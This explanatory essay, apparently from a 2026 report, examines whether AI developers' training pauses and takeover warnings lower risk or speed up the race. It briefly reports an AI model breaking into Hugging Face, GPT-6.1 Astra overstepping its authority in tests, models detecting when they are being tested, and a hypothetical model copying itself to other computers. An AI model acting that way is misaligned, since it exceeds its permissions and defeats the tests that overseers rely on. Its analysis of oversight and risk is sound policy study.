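*OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that Altman had also talked to staff at a company meeting about coordinating a voluntary pause with rival developers, and that agreement might be hard to reach. At the time, OpenAI was so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. A training pause would therefore also have had a commercial benefit, by freeing chips to serve customers. The shortage is a weak explanation for the pause later in September, because that pause began immediately after an incident and ended once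 the repairs were done.

### Anthropic's delay without an incident

In the second part of the essay, published on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The main purpose was to improve the security of its model weights and the quality of its alignment. He wrote that neither an incident nor a credible suspicion of one had caused the delay, and that he would extend it if he wasn't satisfied with the progress by January.

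Anthropic was also holding back general releases of new frontier models until it got better at detecting misuse. It introduced a 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it for research meant to make future models more capable. Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026) reports that Amodei described the wait as experimental, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that it could get longer over time.

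Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt from the wait. The exemption makes sense because a new model may be the best tool for finding its own faults, but it leaves the company to decide what counts as safety work. For example, an engineer could use the new model during the wait to speed up software that runs both safety tests and training experiments. She could honestly call this safety work, even though it would also help build the next model.

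The delay could be costly if it lets a rival get ahead. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, so releasing a model late soon leads to lost sales. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race.

Tech Trenches argues that investors saw no cost in the delay, because Anthropic's shares rose on the day of the essay. They closed up 15.9%, according to an Associated Press report on WPXI, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. But Tech Trenches also points out that a major share index was adding the company at the close of trading that day, which forced index funds to buy the shares. Investors may also have already known about the delay.

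### Was the delay already in the prospectus?

Anthropic published the prospectus for its share sale on 26 October, five weeks before the essay. According to Tech Trenches, the company wrote in the prospectus that it had "recently" chosen to delay pretraining a new base model "for more than a month" to better protect its weights against theft. The passage was in the risk factors, where a company lists what could go wrong for investors.

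The claim is probably right, even though Tech Trenches is a hostile source. It quotes specific words from a public document, where a misquotation would be easy to expose, and the purpose and approximate length match what Amodei later announced. It also quotes a warning that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors", and Yeni Şafak independently quotes the same words from the prospectus.

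If so, Anthropic made the decision by 26 October, before the midterm elections and before its shares started trading on 19 November. That would make the delay more likely to be real, because a false statement in a prospectus can lead to lawsuits. The essay would also look less like an announcement and more like a warmer retelling of something investors could already have read.

### What outsiders can check

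People outside Anthropic did not see the original November date and may not see training start. When StanislavKrym (2026) posted the passage in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, one reader asked whether the company had simply finished pretraining some models and was now using its chips for later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that if the pause were a cover for racing ahead, someone inside the company would probably say so.

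The prospectus only partly resolves this. Based on it, Anthropic probably moved a date, but an ordinary gap in the schedule could have made the date easy to move. For example, a company might plan to start training on 15 November, learn in October that its new chips will arrive late, and spend the extra time on security. It could then truthfully say that it had delayed training to improve security, although it had given up almost nothing by waiting.

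An embedded evaluator could settle the matter with the September schedule and a record of how the company used its chips in November and December. This would be feasible, since METR's researchers worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and may have been there when the company decided on the delay. Amodei says that embedded evaluators have since begun work. Tech Trenches complains that his essay doesn't mention anyone checking the 14-day wait or publishing a log of which jobs used a new model. Such a log would be easy to keep, and outsiders have little reason to rely on the rule without one.

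### Which motives fit the dates

Anthropic's leaders already believed in takeover risk in 2023 and kept training models, so that belief alone can't explain the pauses. It may still have affected how they reacted once something went wrong, since a company that found the idea absurd might have fixed the faulty test environment without pausing.

The timing of the pauses fits incidents much better than it fits public attention. Press coverage of extinction surged in the spring of 2023, and no leading developer paused. OpenAI stopped some of its training by early August 2026, at least a month before Coxon's resignation set off the September wave of warnings, and stopped again immediately after the incident of 20 September. Attention seems to have had more effect on what executives said than on whether companies paused. Altman's discussion of a joint pause became public three days after Coxon's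 posts, and Amodei's essay came out the day after that.

But AI was also less capable in 2023 than in 2026. No 2023 model could have broken into another company unaided, so we don't know how developers would have reacted to such a break-in before the warnings. OpenAI also couldn't have handled the July incident quietly, because Hugging Face disclosed the attack first. We learn a little more from the September incident, since OpenAI reported it itself, but by then journalists and senators were watching the company closely.

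Anthropic's main stated reasons for the November delay were security and alignment. A company can want better security without believing in AI takeover, since any company worth about a trillion dollars has a commercial reason to protect the files that make up its product. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, the company warned investors about spies working for foreign governments and about people who might take jobs there under false identities. Better security also reduces some of the danger to everyone else, because thieves could run a stolen model without Anthropic's safeguards.

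Expected regulation explains the essay better than it explains the decision to delay training, which came before the Democrats won both houses of Congress. In mid-October, Politico reported on a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to Congress. According to Tech Trenches, the bill would have let the government ask a judge to halt a model only if there was an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. Amodei's proposals of 30 November, after the election, were much stricter. He may have changed his mind, or seen that a stricter law was now possible and wanted to help write it.

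Some critics think Anthropic's warnings are marketing. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai describes the company's calls for a slowdown as part of a long effort to strengthen its market position. Tech Trenches lists product launches and financial events next to each warning. One of these events is the confidential filing for a share sale that Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June, three days before an essay on AI that builds itself.

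Timing is weaker evidence than it looks, because Anthropic had so many launches and financial events. Tech Trenches lists four from September to November, on 22 September, 26 October, 9 November and 19 November. Of the 91 days in those months, 70 fell within 11 days of one of these dates. An essay published on a random day in that period would have had about a three-in-four chance of seeming suspiciously close to an event.

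The share sale is a poor explanation for Anthropic's delay. The prospectus mentioned the delay among 93 pages of risks, which would be a strange place to advertise it. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks Anthropic used the prospectus to play down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to pay for safety, so that it would sound like a normal business. The essay that presented the delay as leadership came out after investors had bought their shares, though Anthropic could still benefit from a good reputation with customers, recruits and the new Congress. A share sale is an even worse explanation for OpenAI's pauses, since OpenAI planned to put off its own listing until 2027, according to Yeni Şafak.

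### What rivals did meanwhile

Google announced no pause, though it may have held something back without saying so. It released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker, and said the last ranked first on an index of coding agents. In September a Google manager had said the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement, which Amodei gave as a reason to slow down.

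Meta's position was less clear. In August, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted Meta's speed with OpenAI's restraint, but a month later Zuckerberg disclosed the Muse delay. OpenAI proposed limits on superintelligence in November, but didn't postpone any training to match Anthropic's six-week delay. OpenAI's pauses of two weeks and 11 days had come earlier, for its own reasons. There is no clear case in 2026 of one developer stopping because another had.

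Chinese developers might slow down without deciding to, because they learn a lot from American models. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that they are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow the Americans so closely. If American companies released their models later, Chinese companies would have fewer new models to learn from, and the gap might stay about the same. If American companies instead limited their research, as Anthropic did by postponing pretraining, they would lose some of their lead, though ChinaTalk doubts they would lose all of it.

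### How much time the delays bought

The AI Futures Project thinks Anthropic's steps are in the right direction but too small. Lifland estimates that the six-week delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks his model slightly underestimates the effect. If Anthropic kept to the 14-day wait throughout the period in which AI rapidly improves itself, the wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four.

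A six-week pause could delay progress by only a few days because only pretraining has stopped. Researchers can still improve the current models and test ideas for the next one, so pretraining may resume in January with better methods. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Amodei acknowledges in a note to his essay that smaller-scale research has continued and will make up for some of the lost time, but by no means all of it. He and Lifland disagree about how much time it will recover.

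METR reported in November that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. At twice the old rate, the company could stop all research for six weeks of the year and still make as much progress in the other 46 weeks as it would have made in 92 weeks before.

How Anthropic uses the delay may matter more than the delay itself. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. It had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues and set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. A hundred people is about 2% of its roughly 5,300 employees, but many of them had been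 making models more capable, which few people can do. If they stay in their new jobs after January, Anthropic will go without their work on capabilities for longer than the six-week delay.

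## Whether taking a risk seriously makes it less likely

Anthropic's six-week delay lowers the risk of an AI takeover only if extra care can help prevent one. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks it can. He recalls that when he entered the field, some people talked about building AI as if it were a throw of "grim cosmic dice", with a fixed chance of disaster. He disagreed because he thought the risk depended on how developers built the technology and how societies governed it.

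If he is right, a warning could lower the risk by changing those choices. The argument that it does so has four premises:

1. People who believe the warning act on it.
2. Their action reaches the people who control the risk.
3. What those people then do makes a takeover less likely.
4. Nobody else cancels the improvement.

The argument depends on all four premises, so it can easily fail even if each is probably true. If each had an independent 70% chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would be only 24%.

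### Acting on a belief

Most American voters who thought in 2026 that AI was likely to cause human extinction still cared more about other issues. Other people do nothing because they think a catastrophe is unlikely. The philosopher Huw Price considers this a mistake. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), he argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we should take it seriously.

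He compares AI with commercial flying, where he assumes about 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year, or roughly one accident per 10 million flights. He suggests that rate as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from a technology that could wipe out our species. The two risks are hard to compare, because one is the risk of a single flight and the other covers the whole future of AI. But even someone who takes 1,000 flights in her life has only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious accident, while the median AI researcher in December 2024 gave extinction or permanent disempowerment a 10% chance.

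One objection is that if tiny probabilities count, anyone could block any project by inventing a terrible enough disaster. Price agrees that this worry is reasonable in general, but replies that the probabilities experts give for an AI disaster are far from tiny.

In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) put less trust in such probabilities. They reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support. Some of the papers assumed that a dangerous AI would be conscious or would fear its own death. Bareis and colleagues want regulators to focus on how companies and institutions use AI now.

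A risk can be large even if the papers about it are weak. The review also left out blogs, books and commentaries, where much of the debate takes place, and its literature search dates from September 2024, long before the break-in at Hugging Face. But if Bareis and his colleagues are right about the warnings, people who act on those warnings could guard against the wrong thing. For example, a company that watched its models for signs of consciousness might miss a model that wasn't conscious but was copying itself to other computers.

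### Reaching the people who decide

The space shuttle *Challenger* exploded after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Cold weather had stiffened the rubber seals in its booster rockets. Price tells the story as a lesson in how not to treat a safety team. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the seals' supplier, Thiokol, had warned his managers about them in a memo six months earlier. The day before the launch, he and four colleagues argued for hours that it was too cold to fly. Thiokol's managers at first recommended a delay. But NASA officials objected, one of them asking whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April, and the managers gave in.

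The warning came from the engineers who had designed the part, but they had no veto, and the managers who heard them were worried about the schedule. The Rogers Commission, which investigated the Challenger accident, found that the senior NASA officials who made the final launch decision didn't know that Thiokol had first recommended a delay, or that its engineers still objected. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of losing a shuttle, while engineers at the agency put the actual risk at about 1 in 100.

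Price wrote in 2023 that AI didn't yet have institutions like NASA's, even fallible ones. Developers now have safety teams and published frameworks, but executives who want to launch a model can often overrule the teams and rewrite the frameworks. Those executives also have commercial reasons to carry on. Dave Karpf, who has long written about technology executives' manifestos, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make the risk worse. But in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he argues that this is a reason for regulation and against letting the industry police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race, and preparing to sell shares, when Amodei called for everyone to slow down. A chief executive may sincerely fear a takeover and still decide against a delay each time.

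Some of the people who believe the warnings about AI run the companies developing it, which is an advantage over the shuttle program. Roger Boisjoly, the engineer who warned against launching Challenger, had to persuade his managers and then NASA. Dario Amodei, as chief executive of Anthropic, could delay a training run himself.

### Whether care is enough

Amodei thinks the chance of losing control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see what is going on inside it, and whether they will hold it back if something looks wrong. He also expects well-made AI systems to be among the best defences against badly made ones. He thinks people can make the risks "very small" with the right choices, and says Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

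Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. He calls it a theory of "operational excellence", in which competent work and moderate caution are enough. He agrees that careless developers could make things much worse, and that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. But he expects superintelligence to be far harder to make safe, and considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate for it. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that the company looks great if the problems are difficult but solvable with its methods, and that things look grim for everyone if the problems are much harder than that.

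If care alone is not enough to solve alignment, a developer that takes the danger seriously and builds superintelligence anyway will lower the risk only slightly. Similarly, a careful surgeon in 1800 probably lost fewer patients than a careless one but still could not have transplanted a heart.

Even then, Amodei would be right that the risk isn't fixed, because people could choose not to build the system. The disagreement is about which choices are enough. Amodei rejects stopping development as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. His position therefore depends on careful building and a slower pace being enough.

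The evidence from current models supports both sides. OpenAI's own tests caught GPT-6.1 Astra overstepping its authority, and the company shelved the release, which is how care is supposed to work. But a test catches only the faults a model shows during testing, and some models can already detect when they are being tested. The good behaviour of today's models is also mostly evidence about systems that people can still check, and is weaker evidence about a system that understands its tests better than the testers do.

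### What the other developers do

A careful company can pause only for as long as its lead lasts, unless it is willing to fall behind. In the post *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (2026), the pseudonymous critic CA23 interprets Anthropic's plan as racing to build the most capable AI it thinks it can control, then pausing to use its lead for alignment research. CA23 expects that lead to be less than a month. If alignment takes years, as Lifland believes, a pause that short won't solve it, and a less careful rival could then build the dangerous system.

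But rivals may also copy a careful company. According to CA23, Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. Amodei says a company can do more to raise others' standards if it is in the lead, but admits that being in the lead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic could set a good example from second place. Amodei accepts that this would work to some extent, but with less effect.

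Whether caution spreads depends partly on how developers respond to each other. In *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, Palacio-Vera (2023) distinguishes "trackers", who do what they expect most other people to do, from "hermits", who do the opposite. In a bank run, everyone is a tracker, because each customer withdraws her money if she expects the others to. Drivers trying to avoid a traffic jam are hermits, because each wants the road most others won't take.

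If developers are trackers, one company's visible restraint could encourage others to show restraint too, but a general belief that everyone is racing would keep everyone racing. If they are hermits, restraint by one company may make the others less careful. For example, a rival that saw Anthropic spending heavily on alignment could plan to use whatever Anthropic published and move its own alignment staff to making models more capable.

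Anthropic and OpenAI describe themselves as trackers when they say they can't safely slow down alone. The evidence so far is mostly these statements, since no developer clearly stopped in 2026 because another had. That doesn't prove they were insincere, because a tracker may be waiting for more than one company to stop.

### Predictions that defeat themselves

When a warning leads people to prevent the disaster, the prediction turns out to be wrong. The sociologist Robert K. Merton discussed such self-defeating predictions in a 1936 article, *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action*. His example was Karl Marx's prediction that workers would become ever more miserable as wealth was concentrated in fewer hands. Socialists spread the prediction, workers organised and bargained collectively, and this slowed the process Marx had described. Econlib's *Unintended Consequences*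 gives another example, the warnings that population growth would cause mass starvation. These warnings helped spur the research that made farms more productive.

A prediction is self-defeating if it stops being true because people hear it. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern concluded that this problem made accurate public forecasts of the economy generally impossible. Two papers in 1954 showed that his conclusion was too strong. Herbert Simon studied elections, where a published poll can draw voters to the leader or the underdog. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani studied markets, where suppliers who hear a price forecast may change how much they produce, and so change the price. All three looked for a forecast that would remain correct after people had reacted to it.

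Let P be the published forecast and R(P) the outcome once people have heard it. The forecast is correct if R(P) = P. Simon, Grunberg and Modigliani proved that a correct forecast exists if the possible outcomes lie within a fixed range and R is continuous, meaning a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump.

Suppose publishing a forecast of a disaster can change the disaster's probability. If a forecaster publishes 0%, the true probability can't be lower than her forecast, and if she publishes 100%, it can't be higher. So if the true probability never jumps as her forecast rises from 0% to 100%, the two must be equal at some point in that range.

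The true risk can jump when the published forecast changes slightly. Suppose a government regulates AI only if the published risk is at least 10%, and regulation cuts the risk from 20% to 4%. Any forecast of 10% or more makes the true risk 4%, and any lower forecast leaves it at 20%, so no published forecast can be correct.

Even if a correct forecast exists, the forecaster may be unable to find it. She has to know how people will react, including how much they will believe her, and Palacio-Vera notes that she may never learn this. Jordan (1980) found in *On the predictability of economic events* that, in a more general model of an economy, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

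Perdomo (2025) shows in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that an algorithm can learn to make forecasts that stay accurate after people react to them, if it can issue many forecasts and observe what happens each time. This holds even when a small change in a forecast causes a large change in how people react. A school could use this method to predict which pupils will drop out, but it won't work for an AI takeover, because people by definition can't reverse a takeover and try again.

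Perdomo also shows that an accurate forecast may be useless or harmful. In one of his invented cases, a forecaster who always gives a probability of about 50% is right on average, but her forecasts don't help predict any particular case. If the event were a disaster, it would be better for her to publish 0%, because it would then happen only 1% of the time.

### How a forecast can change the risk

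Here is a simple example with invented numbers. Suppose the risk of a takeover is 4% if developers take care and 20% if they don't. If q is the chance that they take care, the overall risk is

p = 0.20 − 0.16q

Suppose also that developers take care only because of a published forecast f, and that the probability they take care is q = 4f for forecasts up to 25%.

| Published forecast | Chance that developers take care | Actual risk |
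|---|---|---|
| 4% | 16% | 17.4% |
| 12.2% | 48.8% | 12.2% |
| 20% | 80% | 7.2% |

A forecaster could publish 20%, the true risk if developers are careless, or 4%, the true risk if they are careful. If she publishes 20%, her forecast probably makes them careful, the risk falls to 7.2%, and critics can say that she exaggerated almost threefold. If she publishes 4%, few of them take care and the risk is 17.4%. The only forecast that matches the resulting risk is about 12.2%, the solution to f = 0.20 − 0.64f, where f is the published forecast and the right-hand side is the risk after publication.

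The accurate forecast leaves the risk five percentage points higher than the alarming one, so a forecaster who wants to prevent a takeover has a reason to exaggerate. But readers may eventually notice the exaggeration. If they then trusted her half as much, so that q = 2f, publishing a forecast of 20% would reduce the risk only to 13.6%.

The example also unfairly assumes that developers would never take care without a forecast. If there was already a 50% chance that they would, the risk before any warning was 12%. A warning that raised the chance of care to 80% would then lower the risk by 4.8 points, compared with 12.8 points if they would otherwise have done nothing. Care may also achieve much less if alignment is very hard. Suppose it lowers the risk only from 20% to 18%. Even a warning that raised the chance of care from zero to 80% would then lower the risk only to 18.4%.

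Adding developers also weakens the effect. Suppose there are four, each has an 80% chance of taking care, independently of the others, and the risk is low only if all four do. The chance of that is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%, so the risk is about 13.4%, compared with 7.2% for one developer. To bring it back to 7.2%, each of the four would need about a 95% chance of taking care.

Real developers don't decide independently, since they read the same news and face many of the same laws. If a law with an 80% chance of passing would make all four take care, and none of them would without it, the risk would be 7.2% again. This is a good reason to work on rules that bind every developer, even if persuading one company would be easier. The example may also overstate the risk by counting too many developers, because a careless company years behind the others may not be able to build anything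 dangerous.

### Sleepwalk bias and conditional forecasts

In 2016 Stefan Schubert coined the term "sleepwalk bias" for people's tendency to underestimate how much others will do to avoid a disaster. He suggested that people have this bias because extending a trend is easier than working out how people will react to it, and because they often confuse a prediction of what will happen with a warning about what will happen if nobody acts. If researchers who expect an AI takeover have this bias, their estimates of its likelihood are too high.

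Schubert didn't claim that people always act in time. It is easy to find both disasters that people predicted and then avoided and warnings that failed, such as those before the collapse of major fisheries. Measuring the bias would require a representative sample of past warnings, which would be hard to collect because people soon forget most of them. The idea could also do harm if too many people believed it. If everyone assumes that others will prevent a takeover, nobody has much reason to help, as when the forecaster in the example publishes 4%.

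A blog post, *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating*, recommends conditional forecasts instead of a single number. In its example, a forecaster would publish a risk of 20% if developers don't take care and 4% if they do. People's reactions to these forecasts don't make either one false. A legislator could also see from them that taking care lowers the risk by 16 percentage points, which she couldn't learn from a single figure of 12.2%.

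Some of the disagreement among experts might also come from different assumptions about how the world will respond to the risk. One researcher may say 30% because he assumes governments will do nothing, and another 5% because she assumes strict regulation, even though they agree about everything else. Marcus Williams of OpenAI avoided this confusion by stating a condition with his 70% estimate.

The post uses the same idea to explain why climate scientists often sound more alarmed in the popular media than in their papers. If they told the public that governments would probably respond and avoid the worst outcomes, they might weaken the worry that makes governments respond.

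Conditional forecasts also have this problem. As Schubert pointed out, everyone knows that people will do something, so a warning about what will happen if nobody acts may be less effective than an unconditional prediction of disaster. Journalists may also leave out the condition and report only the 20% in a headline.

Another difficulty is that developers may slow down mainly when their models have started to behave alarmingly. The risk in those cases could be high even if slowing down always helps, just as people who take heart medicine have more heart attacks than people who don't. A forecast of the risk if developers slow down therefore may not show what slowing down would achieve. Forecasters can reduce this problem by specifying a cause for the slowdown that is unrelated to the models' behaviour, such as a law requiring all developers to wait a year.

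### Warnings about earlier technologies

Many 20th-century computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they could treat 2000 as 1900. In the 1990s programmers warned that banks, power stations and other essential services might fail. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars checking and repairing their systems, and very little went wrong on 1 January 2000.

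The year 2000 bug caused a hospital computer in Sheffield to miscalculate the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women. But countries that had spent much less on repairs, such as Italy and South Korea, also had few serious problems. This suggests that much of the spending was unnecessary, and that repairing systems after they failed would often have been good enough. The comparison is imperfect because those countries also benefited from software that suppliers had corrected for customers elsewhere. The warnings probably prevented a lot of expensive disruption, but nobody knows how much, and there is little evidence that they prevented a catastrophe.

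We know much more about what would have happened to the ozone layer if governments had not acted. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, would destroy the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a severe loss of ozone over Antarctica, and two years later governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut CFC production. In 2009 Paul Newman of NASA and his colleagues simulated a world without such rules, in which production grew by 3% a year. About two-thirds of the world's ozone was gone by 2065 in their simulation.

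The growth rate assumed for CFC use is a guess, since some customers might have stopped buying CFCs anyway. But the chemistry is well understood, so the case is strong evidence that a warning led to action that prevented great harm. Conditions for acting on the warning were unusually good, though. A few companies made most of the CFCs, scientists could measure the damage, and substitutes were available or in development. Even so, DuPont, the largest producer, opposed regulation for years before it agreed to stop making CFCs. In the case of AI, nobody has a substitute for superintelligence or a way to measure how close a takeover is.

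An averted disaster looks much like a false alarm, because in both cases people see the burden of the precautions and no disaster. In the example with one developer, suppose the forecaster published 20%, the developer probably took care, and the risk fell to 7.2%. The chance of no takeover is then 92.8%, compared with 100% if the danger was imaginary. Someone who initially thought the two explanations equally likely should be only 52% confident, after no takeover happened, that the danger was imaginary. In practice many people become far more confident than that, and the year 2000 problem is now a standard example of hype. This makes people harder to persuade with the next warning, even if the last one worked.

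Oil companies are the most worrying precedent, because some of them understood the danger early and carried on. In 1977 a senior scientist at Exxon told its executives that burning fossil fuels was probably warming the planet. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes found that between 63% and 83% of the projections by the company's scientists accurately predicted later warming. The company nevertheless kept expanding its oil business and for many years publicly emphasised doubts about climate science, though it denies misleading anyone.

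If Exxon alone had produced less oil, competitors would probably have sold more, and the climate would be much the same. Exxon might have made a larger difference by supporting limits on emissions in the 1980s, but nobody can tell whether governments would have adopted them. Many governments had heard warnings about climate change from their own scientists, as Exxon had, and did little.

AI executives have a stronger personal reason to be careful than oil executives did, because a takeover could harm them and their families within a few years. They have also warned the public about the danger and asked for regulation. But Exxon could truthfully have said that other companies would sell the oil if it didn't, and AI developers give much the same reason for continuing to train more capable models.

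## How attention can speed up the race to build advanced AI

Fear of AI helped to create at least two of the leading AI developers. This is the best-documented way that attention to the danger may have sped up the race. Warnings might also attract investors, frighten rivals into hurrying, or bring in money for safety work that lets companies build and release more powerful systems. These effects are all plausible, but the evidence for them consists of a few cases, some philosophical work and a mathematical model.

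### Worried founders

Shane Legg, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual tasks as well as people) and use it to solve humanity's problems. TIME reports that Legg has since led the company's technical work on making such systems behave as their creators intend. In a 2011 interview, he called AI his number one risk for the century. Elon Musk, an early investor, said in 2014 that he had invested to keep an eye on AI. But because the founders' stated purpose was to build the technology, they would probably have tried even if no one had warned about its risks.

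OpenAI's origins are much better documented, because Musk's lawsuit against the company made its founders' emails public. In February 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator, wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Three months later he emailed Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI", and in June he wrote that safety should be a "first-class requirement". He also suggested waiting until the lab had started before releasing a letter about regulation. Musk replied, "Agree on all". *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* reproduces the exchange.

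In November, Altman planned bylaws requiring the board to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity, according to an email that OpenAI itself has published. Altman had a reason to stress safety to Musk, who was rich and known for worrying about AI. But Altman had already said much the same in public, so he was probably sincere.

Musk's 2026 testimony is weaker evidence, because he was describing old private conversations in a lawsuit he wanted to win. He testified that OpenAI exists because Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, called him a "speciesist" for caring more about humans than AI (Dawn, *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*). He also claimed to have warned President Obama about AI in 2015 (Axios, *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI*, 2026). Still, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes evidence, submitted before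 the trial, that Musk and Altman agreed in 2015 to build AI more safely than Google and Facebook.

OpenAI's founders worried about who would control AI as well as about an AI takeover. In February 2016 Musk wrote that a DeepMind victory would be very bad news because of the company's "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI CEO* (2026) describes the founders' shared concern as AI in the hands of any one person or for-profit company, which someone could fear even if they expected AI itself to be perfectly obedient.

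In a court filing, OpenAI (2025) put its donations between 2016 and 2020 at about $133 million and argued that by 2017 it clearly needed more capital than donations could supply. It set up a for-profit arm, and Microsoft invested $13 billion between 2019 and 2023. Musk sued, and claimed that Altman "stole a charity". In May 2026 an advisory jury found in less than two hours that Musk had sued too late, and the judge agreed. The court therefore did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. Musk's lawyer said he would appeal. Musk's own AI company, xAI, was for-profit from the start, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*.

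Amodei writes that he joined the field in 2014 because he thought AI could speed up medical research, and that he came to see the risks soon afterwards. He helped found Anthropic on the theory that a careful company could lower the overall risk from AI. He wrote this account six years later, as the company's chief executive, and has an interest in defending the decision to start it. But the founders did leave OpenAI over safety, so worry about the risks clearly played a large part in that decision.

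### Does another careful company help?

In January 2016 someone whose name is blacked out in the emails warned Musk that giving away OpenAI's research would not solve the safety problem and could make it worse. Ilya Sutskever, one of the founders, answered that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI, but that sharing everything was the right strategy in the meantime, partly because it helped with recruitment. Musk replied, "Yup". OpenAI did become less open, and at the trial Musk's lawyer criticized it for this.

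The founders had also joined a bidding war before they announced the lab. On launch day Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to everyone at OpenAI, and he proposed raising salaries. OpenAI had offered the founding team $175,000 a year each, and it gave them another $100,000 the day after the launch. Two months later Musk told colleagues that they would "get whipped by Deepmind" unless they hired the best people in the world, and that the company needed a high sense of urgency. Poaching mostly moves researchers from one employer to another, but high pay also draws more people into the field.

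OpenAI very probably made its competitors move faster, though it is much less clear that it made them more careful. Google had built a chatbot but kept it from general release, then announced a public rival to ChatGPT within ten weeks of its launch. Anthropic had trained a first version of Claude by the summer of 2022 and held it back, partly to avoid setting off a race, but ChatGPT set one off a few months later. OpenAI's defenders can reply that advanced AI was coming anyway, because Google researchers had published the design behind OpenAI's language models in 2017 and chips kept improving.

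The case for Anthropic is better, since the race would have gone on without it and other companies seem to have copied some of its safety practices. But it also became another strong competitor in the race. Hassabis told an audience that DeepMind was "only one actor in this now", alongside five or six other leaders and the Chinese labs, according to Fortune (2026). At an event described by Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), he worried about a "race to the bottom".

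Suppose the risk of an AI takeover is 20% without a careful company. If such a company has a one-in-three chance of building the decisive system first, and its care would halve the risk in that case, founding it lowers the overall risk to about 16.7%. But the extra competition may also mean that the system is built sooner. If each lost year of preparation adds one percentage point, losing three years raises the risk to 19.7%, which makes founding the company barely worthwhile, while losing four raises it to 20.7%, which is worse than not founding it.

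Nobody knows the real numbers. The people who have to guess them are usually founders who want to build AI and have a strong incentive to overestimate how much their own care would help.

### Warnings as advertising

*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) sets out the argument that talk of extinction is good for business. Such talk makes a company's technology sound powerful and its jobs sound important. It also encourages investment by supporting the view that AI will be extremely powerful, which fuels races to build it. If this argument is right, academics who raise the alarm in good faith may be helping companies they distrust.

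A warning about AI takeover could impress investors with a model's supposed power. Their money would then pay for more chips and researchers, and the next model would arrive sooner. Bristow and colleagues support these claims mainly with commentary and journalism, which can show that people suspect such an effect but not how large it is.

ChatGPT explains most of the investment better than warnings about AI do. Microsoft agreed to its $10 billion deal with OpenAI in January 2023, less than two months after the chatbot's release. The open letter calling for a pause came two months after the deal, and the statement on extinction came four months after it. By the time of the deal, investors could try the product and watch millions of other people use it, so they didn't need warnings to learn that AI was powerful.

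The advertising theory fits Microsoft's first investment in OpenAI better. Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019, five months after OpenAI announced that GPT-2 was too risky to release in full. But OpenAI had been looking for capital since 2017, so it would have been talking to investors even without the warning.

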